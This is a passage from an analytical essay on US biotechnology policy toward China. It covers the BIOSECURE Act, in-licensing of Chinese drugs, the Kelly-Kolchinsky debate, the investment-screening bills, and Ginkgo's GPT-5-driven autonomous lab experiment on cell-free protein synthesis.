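In his written testimony, Kelly said it would be "unwise" for the United States or its partners to rely on China for "fundamental R&D services or essential biosecurity tools". He wrote that Ginkgo saw BGI "everywhere" in its work abroad, and that BGI seemed to be giving away equipment and services. He cited Israel, which relied on BGI to expand Covid testing early in the pandemic. He gave no prices or contract terms. BGI was a competitor of Ginkgo, which was working with Illumina, BGI's American rival, to expand its own network for detecting pathogens. When Gallagher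 suggested that Ginkgo must have better technology than BGI, Kelly said, "I certainly think so".

The BIOSECURE Act would do little to stop foreign health ministries from accepting free laboratories from BGI, because it controls American federal money and the ministries aren't spending any. The Act could reduce BGI's income from the United States, but it wouldn't give the ministries an alternative to BGI.

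Kelly's remedy was to compete for those customers. Krishnamoorthi asked about stronger export controls, citing ANDE, an American company whose DNA machines had ended up with Chinese police. Kelly agreed that military and police uses were a concern and said preventing misuse was critical, but he also wanted American technology and standards to become the basis for the field worldwide. His model was the internet. He said the United States had spread open standards there, and China had shut out American companies because it disliked the openness. He wanted the American DNA database he had proposed in 2021 to be similarly open to China.

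Kelly incorrectly told the committee that the discussion around WuXi was about biologics, and described China's growing share of their production. His concern fits WuXi Biologics, but Gallagher had just named WuXi AppTec, a separate company with a large trade in small molecules. Of the two, only WuXi AppTec was in the Pentagon's June 2026 listing, which caused so much trouble that summer, as the headline of Pharma Manufacturing's *Why wasn’t WuXi Biologics added to DoD’s 1260H List like WuXi AppTec?* indicates.

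### The case against the Act

The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), the industry's main trade group, objected early. In February 2024, its then chief executive wrote to Gallagher that the committee's effort was "misguided". According to Gallagher, the letter also claimed that Congress has no role in identifying threats to national security, but he was attacking the letter and may not have presented its argument at its strongest. BIO later changed its position and supported the bill.

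The objection had some merit, though. A company that Congress names in a statute has few ways to contest the facts, whereas WuXi AppTec could make the Pentagon produce its evidence and show that it was wrong. The enacted version is better in this respect because the budget office must give notice and allow a review before it designates a company on its own findings, and a designated company can petition for removal. The Act's reliance on the Pentagon's list is weaker, because a mistake in that list can carry over into the Act.

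The companies deny the underlying accusation. WuXi AppTec told customers that none of its executives or directors has any military or political party affiliation, according to Fierce Pharma's *WuXi AppTec lands on Pentagon blacklist, facing Biosecure ban*. BGI has said that it has no links to the Chinese government or military and that neither controls it. BGI's denial is harder to accept. Krishnamoorthi cited a Reuters report that it had worked with the People's Liberation Army to study the genes of Tibetans and Uyghurs, and CSET had already found that several government-backed funds had invested in it. The same may not be true of WuXi AppTec, which is a good reason to judge the companies separately.

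The best practical argument against the Act is probably that American companies depend on Chinese suppliers. Holland & Knight (2026) noted that WuXi AppTec works with many American drug and biotechnology companies. Greenberg Traurig estimates that moving production of a biologic to another manufacturer takes 12 to 24 months, and regulators have to approve the new site. If many companies move at once, they will compete for the same limited capacity, and some drugs will arrive later or cost more. Clancy conceded at the hearing that BGI and WuXi succeed because they "offer a superior product in many cases".

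The long transition period addresses much of this concern. If an orderly change of suppliers takes up to two years, a sudden cutoff during a conflict would be far worse, so there is reason to start early. But starting early only helps if companies have other suppliers to move to, and the Act doesn't fund new factories.

That is why some people think building American capacity matters more than restricting China's. Representative Jake Auchincloss, who co-sponsored the 2024 bill, said at the same hearing that the country could not win leadership through protectionist prohibitions or industrial policy. He wanted stronger protection for intellectual property, more skilled immigration, and research spending of 6 percent of GDP, up from about 3 percent. O'Toole said "shame on us" that the United States did not have the world's biggest gene bank.

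In his testimony, Kelly asked for more American capacity and did not ask Congress to restrict any Chinese company. He was also happy for Chinese manufacturers to build plants in the United States.

The Act works against Kelly on that point. WuXi AppTec has been building a manufacturing campus in Delaware that it expected to open by the end of 2026, according to PharmaSource's *WuXi AppTec Faces BIOSECURE Act Implications Following U.S. Listing*. But the Act restricts companies regardless of where their plants are, so if the budget office lists WuXi AppTec, federally funded projects will not be able to use the Delaware plant either.

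Kelly was not worried about spying at such plants. Yet a contract manufacturer of biologics grows its customers' cells, and Kelly had warned in 2021 how easily someone with an engineered cell can work out its design. A plant in Delaware would make supplies safer in a crisis, but it would not stop a Chinese owner from copying those cells.

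## The dispute over drugs licensed from China, 2025–2026

Kelly kept campaigning after he left the Commission. In June 2025 he joined Mike Gallagher, who had left Congress, for the Hudson Institute's *Why the US Needs to Win the Biotechnology Race against the CCP* (2025). In 2024 he had worried about where companies manufacture drugs, but by 2026 he was more worried about where they discover them. His principal concern was "frontier biolabs" moving to China, according to Axios' *Biopharma divides over China response* (2026). His main evidence was the growth of in-licensing, which means buying the rights to develop and sell a drug that another company discovered.

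### Why drug companies buy from China

The buyer of a license pays part of the price upfront and promises more if the drug does well in trials, wins approval and sells. In 2025, Pfizer paid the Chinese company 3SBio $1.25 billion upfront for the rights to a cancer drug outside China, in a deal worth up to $6 billion, according to the data company IQVIA (2026). Some buyers commit before anyone has tested the drug in people, as Novo Nordisk did in September 2026 with a drug from Hengrui that resembles the new obesity treatments (Waldron, 2026, *Novo agrees $2.6B deal*).

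Both sides need these deals. Large Western drug companies will soon lose patents worth $250 billion, and many Chinese biotech companies are short of cash because venture funding has dried up and Beijing is holding down health spending, according to Groenewegen-Lau's *How China's Biotech Is Changing Global Ecosystems* (2025).

Chinese drugs are also cheaper to discover. Kelly says in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research* that this is because China has as many scientists as the United States, they are just as good, and they earn less. Since most biology is still manual work, lower pay means more research per dollar. R&D World cites estimates by the consulting firm McKinsey that Chinese companies run discovery programs for a third to a half of the usual global cost, and get from early discovery to an application for human trials 50 to 70 percent faster.

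Clinical trials are also faster in China. Kelly said a first human trial takes six months there and about two and a half years in the United States. According to Kolchinsky and Cameron's *The paradox of biotech protectionism* (2026), official review no longer explains much of this difference, because both countries now have a 30-day review period. They point instead to large Chinese hospitals, which have five to ten times the patient density of American academic centers and can therefore enroll enough patients sooner. China also has a separate route for trials that doctors start themselves. Kolchinsky and Cameron concede that some of those trials have had problems with consent and oversight, and that the FDA sometimes asks for further studies before it accepts the results.

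### What the licensing figures count

Kelly told Sequoia that "forty percent-plus" of the new drugs big companies bought from startups in the latest quarter had come from China, up from less than 5 percent three years earlier. TBPN Digest's *Jason Kelly on Ginkgo Bioworks* (2026), a summary of a February interview, describes the same rise over two years instead of three. John Moolenaar, who now chairs the House select committee on China, told the Treasury in May 2026 that the share had risen from zero in 2020 to 48 percent in 2025.

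These figures measure different things. So do an estimate by the data firm Evaluate, which Axios reported, and one in Gibson Dunn's *2026 Life Sciences Industry Outlook*.

| Source | What the share is a share of | Earlier | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQVIA | Drugs that big companies licensed | Just under 30% (2024) | 40% |
| Moolenaar | Large licensing deals, $50 million or more | 0% (2020) | 48% |
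| Evaluate, in Axios | Total potential value of deals | 5% (five years ago) | 42% |
| Gibson Dunn | Upfront payments, January to September | Not given | About 30% |

Kelly's figure of 40 percent is therefore sound, but his starting point is doubtful. His claim that the share was less than 5 percent two years before February 2026 is hard to reconcile with IQVIA's figure for 2024, which was already close to 30 percent. A starting date of 2020 or 2021 fits the other figures much better.

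Kelly also described the 40 percent figure as if it covered everything that big drug companies buy from startups. IQVIA counts only licenses, and American startups get much of their money when a large company takes them over. Between 2021 and 2025, US biotech companies received $399 billion upfront from takeovers, while Chinese companies received $18 billion upfront from licensing and similar deals, according to Kolchinsky and Cameron. This comparison is also biased, because a takeover buys a whole company and a license buys the rights to one drug in some countries. Still, 40 percent of licenses is considerably less than 40 percent of the market for new drugs.

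The dollar totals need an even larger discount. Moolenaar valued Chinese licensing deals in 2025 at $136 billion, while IQVIA, which excludes AI-focused partnerships, valued them at $105 billion. Only $5.6 billion of the larger sum was upfront cash. Kolchinsky and Cameron expect companies to pay about 20 percent of the rest, for a total of roughly $32 billion. Western deals also include promised payments that are never made, so this is no reason to dismiss China's share. China's share of upfront payments, about 30 percent, is probably the most cautious measure, and it is still very large for a country that hardly figured in this market in 2020.

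The average upfront payment in deals between Western and Chinese companies also rose, from $52 million in 2022 to $172 million in early 2026, according to Fierce Pharma's *As China biotech crackdown calls reverberate in Washington, the pushback gets louder*. Buyers are unlikely to pay that much for cheap copies. Alexis Borisy, an American biotech investor, said in July that anyone who thought Chinese companies only improved on known drugs was "completely wrong".

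### The warning about Kendall Square

Borisy was speaking at a science summit in Kendall Square, the district of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where many American biotech companies have their laboratories. Kelly told the same audience, "The Chinese are coming. And we are losing." *Chinese Competition And The Future Of Science* (Dogum, 2026) reports that he said the country was "in the process of losing Kendall Square".

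Kendall Square is in trouble. About 23 percent of Cambridge's laboratory space is vacant, up from almost none in 2022, and Massachusetts biotech companies raised $6.85 billion in venture capital in 2025, the least since 2019, according to Cambridge Day (2026). The evidence that China is the cause is weaker. Funding has fallen since 2021, when Chinese drugs made up only a small part of deals. A spokesman for MassBio, the state's trade group, partly blamed the decline on general investors who rushed in during the pandemic and then left. In the latest quarter, companies took up more laboratory space than they gave up.

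Drew Armstrong of Endpoints News, a trade publication, told Cambridge Day about a more direct link. He described "ultralight" American companies with five to ten employees that send most of their laboratory work to China. Such a company needs hardly any space in Cambridge and trains few young scientists. If many companies work this way, Kelly is right about the mechanism, but Armstrong did not give a number.

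Others at the summit were calmer. Noubar Afeyan, a co-founder of Moderna, said "We need to worry, but only so much", because American biotech has large advantages. Samarth Kulkarni, who runs CRISPR Therapeutics, called China's rise "a good thing" because the United States does better when it has competition. He was more concerned about whether the country would keep paying for basic science and attracting talent. Kelly had asked for something similar in 2021. Neither Afeyan nor Kulkarni disputed that Chinese companies are gaining.

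### Kelly against Kolchinsky

Peter Kolchinsky manages RA Capital, a Boston investment firm. After the firm invested in a company with a gene-editing therapy licensed from China, Kelly accused him on X of "working against US startups and US biotech scientists". Kolchinsky complained of protectionism, and the quarrel spread to LinkedIn. On August 6, 2026, Endpoints News hosted both men on stage at MIT with Fiona Murray, an MIT professor who chairs NATO's venture fund.

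Kelly wanted to keep every drug that originated in China out of the United States, according to The Tech's *Endpoints News presents 'The China biotech debate'* (2026). This was a big change from 2024, when he had not asked Congress to restrict any Chinese company and had welcomed Chinese drug factories in the United States.

He began from the claim that biotechnology is a general-purpose technology whose main commercial use happens to be medicine. Whoever has the drug discovery industry has the jobs, and so the people who know how to engineer cells for any other purpose. His proof that this matters for national security was Covid. He said "three thousand letters of RNA" had killed 1.2 million Americans and put an aircraft carrier out of action, as Dogum (2026) reported in *What The China Biotech Debate Reveals About U.S. Drug Discovery*. (The virus's genome has about 30,000 letters.)

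The argument about jobs is a good argument for having a discovery industry at home. By Kelly's own estimate, drugs are 85 percent of the biotechnology market, so no other industry is large enough to keep those scientists employed. But the argument does not show that licensing a finished molecule is dangerous in itself. Kolchinsky and Cameron answer that treating all of biotechnology as a security matter is like banning cooperation on anything that involves physics. They want the government to name the particular knowledge it needs to protect.

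Kelly did badly on this point in the debate. He compared his ban to the rule against Chinese and Russian software in American autonomous vehicles. When Kolchinsky asked for the reason behind that rule, Kelly could only say that the president had declared the software a security risk, and people in the audience called out for a rationale. The obvious rationale is that a foreign supplier could use the software to collect data or interfere with the car, but this does not apply to a pill that an American company makes in an American plant.

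#### Can Washington use its market as leverage?

Kelly said that every Chinese startup plans to sell its drug in the United States, so Washington can decide which drugs get in. He put the American share of the world drug market at 70 percent, but The Tech found a figure of around half in most reports. Kelly may have been thinking of profits, since Kolchinsky and Cameron put the American share of those at more than 70 percent. Even half the market would give Washington plenty of leverage.

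Kolchinsky's reply is that Chinese drugs would come in through Europe. He and Cameron describe how this would work if Congress stopped American companies from licensing Chinese drugs and the FDA from considering Chinese trial data:

1. A Chinese company tests its drug for safety in Australia and then for signs of benefit in China.
2. It licenses the drug to a European company, which makes it in Europe and repeats the middle stage of testing outside China.
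3. The FDA lets the European company add American patients to the final trial, on the strength of the new data.
4. The European company applies for approval with no Chinese data in the file.

Americans would still take the drug and pay for it, but European companies would earn the profits. This is a strong objection to a ban on licensing but a much weaker one to Kelly's proposal, because a law could bar any drug discovered in China, whoever owned it later. Kolchinsky and Cameron accept that Congress could write such a law, but they doubt it would last once a drug was saving lives everywhere except in the United States. The main drawback of Kelly's position is that it would deny some patients the best treatment for their disease.

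Kelly also demanded that China pay more for drugs. He said Americans pay the high prices that support drug development and that China, like other countries, "free-rides" on them. China does pay little for new medicines, but low prices at home are one reason Chinese companies need American customers. If Beijing paid more, China's drug industry would be richer and depend less on the United States, and Kelly would lose some of the leverage he wants to use.

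Andrew Baum, an adviser to Pfizer's chief executive, told the same event that US price controls were a bigger threat to the industry's returns than Chinese competition. He did not expect China to have a competitive multinational drug company for about ten years. Pfizer benefits from the present arrangement, having signed a deal worth up to about $10.5 billion with China's Innovent in May. But lower American prices would also shrink the market that Kelly regards as Washington's main source of leverage.

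#### Where would the money go?

Kolchinsky rejected ban supporters' assumption that investors who could not buy Chinese drugs would back American science. "That's not at all what I would do," he said. He argued that without deals for Chinese drugs, his firm would not be building American companies around those drugs or hiring Americans to run the companies.

Kolchinsky knows what his own firm would do, but he has an interest in the answer. Only twelve of RA Capital's more than 200 companies are developing drugs licensed from China, so the firm's experience is weak evidence about the rest of the market. Jacob Becraft, who runs the American company Strand Therapeutics, disagrees with him and says that money going to China deprives ambitious American technology of funding. PitchBook's *The Chinese Biopharma Landscape* (2026) notes that early-stage American drugs are short of funding. Becraft's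 view would explain the shortage, but so would the end of the pandemic boom. If the money did not go to China, some would probably go to American laboratories and some would leave biotech altogether, but nobody in the debate estimated the split.

The two sides also focus on different jobs. Kolchinsky and Cameron stress that most drug spending goes to late-stage trials, which mostly take place outside China because they have to include patients like those in the United States. Kelly is concerned with jobs in drug discovery, which a country could lose even if it kept the late-stage trials. He described an event that encouraged disadvantaged students to enter biotech, where company representatives boasted of their connections in China. "Where are these kids going to work?" he asked.

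Manufacturing is the one subject on which Kolchinsky and Cameron are tougher than Kelly was in 2024. They want the FDA to require that drugs for Americans be made outside China, and they want American majority control of any Chinese company's US sales business. They are less worried about discovery because a government can override a patent in an emergency and have someone else make the drug. That works well for small molecules, but a biologic is harder to copy without the cells that produce it, so a second source should be arranged before a crisis.

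### The bills in Congress

The main proposal is the Biotech Investment National Security Act, which Moolenaar and the Democrat Debbie Dingell introduced in June 2026. It would extend the Treasury's screening of American investment abroad to biotechnology and cover licenses as well as joint ventures and shareholdings. The Pentagon would have 60 days to report on whether American money in Chinese biotech harms national security. Senators Pete Ricketts and Elissa Slotkin introduced a Senate version on the day of the MIT debate (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Prevent “Offshoring Biotech Industry to Communist China”*).

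The sponsors say the bill would screen deals, not ban them. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that it would work as a ban anyway, because drug deals depend on timing and certainty. How close it came to a ban would depend on how quickly the Treasury decided and how often it refused. Kolchinsky's objection about Europe also applies to the bill, since it would restrict American buyers but not their European rivals.

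Greenberg Traurig points out that existing law already lets the Treasury extend screening to new technologies by regulation, so it could include biotechnology whether or not Congress passes the bill. A lawyer at Hogan Lovells thought the first rules were unlikely to ban all licensing, according to Fierce Pharma's *As calls for COINS Act expansion grow*.

Neither The Tech nor Dogum reports that Kelly endorsed the bill at the debate. The only measure he clearly backed there was his own proposed ban on Chinese drugs, which goes much further than the bill. Murray, who called China a "peer adversary", supported using economic policy to protect the industry but rejected a complete split with China.

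### Robots in place of cheap labor

Kelly proposes to cut the cost of American research by automating it. "You've got to kill the bench, or else we lose the industry," he told R&D World. If China's advantage is cheaper scientists doing manual work, automating that work would remove the advantage. The competition would then depend on who can invest the most in machines, and Kelly thinks the United States would win it.

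Ordinary laboratory robots repeat one experiment thousands of times. Kelly compares them to a subway, which runs only on its own line, and wants something more like a driverless car. Ginkgo's autonomous lab consists of carts, each with a robotic arm and a piece of equipment, joined by a track that carries samples between them. A scientist or an AI model can order different experiments on the same machines. Kelly said that chemicals and other supplies account for less than 5 percent of research spending today, and most of the rest goes to people and buildings. He wants to raise the share spent on supplies to 90 percent and get ten times as much data per dollar. He cited no working laboratory that had reached these goals.

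His best evidence is an experiment with OpenAI, which the company announced in February in *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026). In this method, scientists break cells open and put the contents in a tube with a piece of DNA, and the cells' machinery makes the protein that the DNA encodes. The method is useful but expensive, and a Stanford laboratory had set the record for lowest cost the previous August.

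GPT-5 designed a batch of experiments, and Ginkgo's robots ran them in plastic plates with 384 tiny wells. The model then analyzed the results and designed the next batch. It passed the Stanford record after four rounds and finished after six. The whole project took six months and 36,000 experiments, according to R&D World. (Kelly told Sequoia that each round used a hundred plates, but 36,000 wells would fill only about 94, so he was probably giving the total.)

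The 40 percent reduction that Kelly often mentions is in cost per gram of protein. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* also reports a 27 percent increase in protein per liter. The test used a standard fluorescent protein, and the final cost was $422 per gram, which implies a previous best of about $700.

This improves on expert work and shows that a model can run a long series of experiments. Kelly credited the number of experiments more than the model's intelligence. But the comparison was with Stanford's published result, not with human scientists using the same robots, so it does not show how much the AI added. The task also had a clear target that the robots could measure. Drug discovery is harder because a molecule can work as intended in lab tests and still fail in patients.

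The government has started to buy these laboratories. TBPN Digest reports a $47 million contract with the Department of Energy for 115 robots at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. Kelly told Sequoia the number was 97, but he also mentioned 18 that he had already opened with the energy secretary, which would bring the total to 115. The contract shows that there is demand, but we won't know whether research there is cheaper until the laboratory has results.

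Kelly has a direct commercial interest in restrictions on Chinese drugs and laboratories, which would push some research back to the United States, where Ginkgo could compete for it. Ginkgo sells laboratory robots, charges a subscription for each one and runs experiments for customers in Boston. Kelly told investors on Ginkgo Bioworks' (2026) second-quarter earnings call that the company's goal for 2026 is to "win in this new category of autonomous labs". Ginkgo needs the business, since its revenue fell from $227 million in 2024 to $170 million in 2025, and a restructuring that began in 2024 cut more than half its workforce.

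Even if the robots work as well as Kelly hopes, they speed up only the stage before human trials. Suppose an American company used them to finish its laboratory work a year before a Chinese rival. By Kelly's own figures, its first trial would take two and a half years and the rival's six months, so the rival would still have results from patients a year earlier. Chinese laboratories can also buy robots, and BGI has already shown how fast a company with state money can catch up on equipment.

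Kelly knows that trials are a problem and expects the FDA to match Australia's faster system soon. American companies already run many early safety trials in Australia, mostly on healthy volunteers. The gap is harder to close in the next stage, which needs people with the disease. Kolchinsky and Cameron suggest simpler approval for early trials, better pay for participants, and a guarantee that the pay will not disqualify them from Medicaid.
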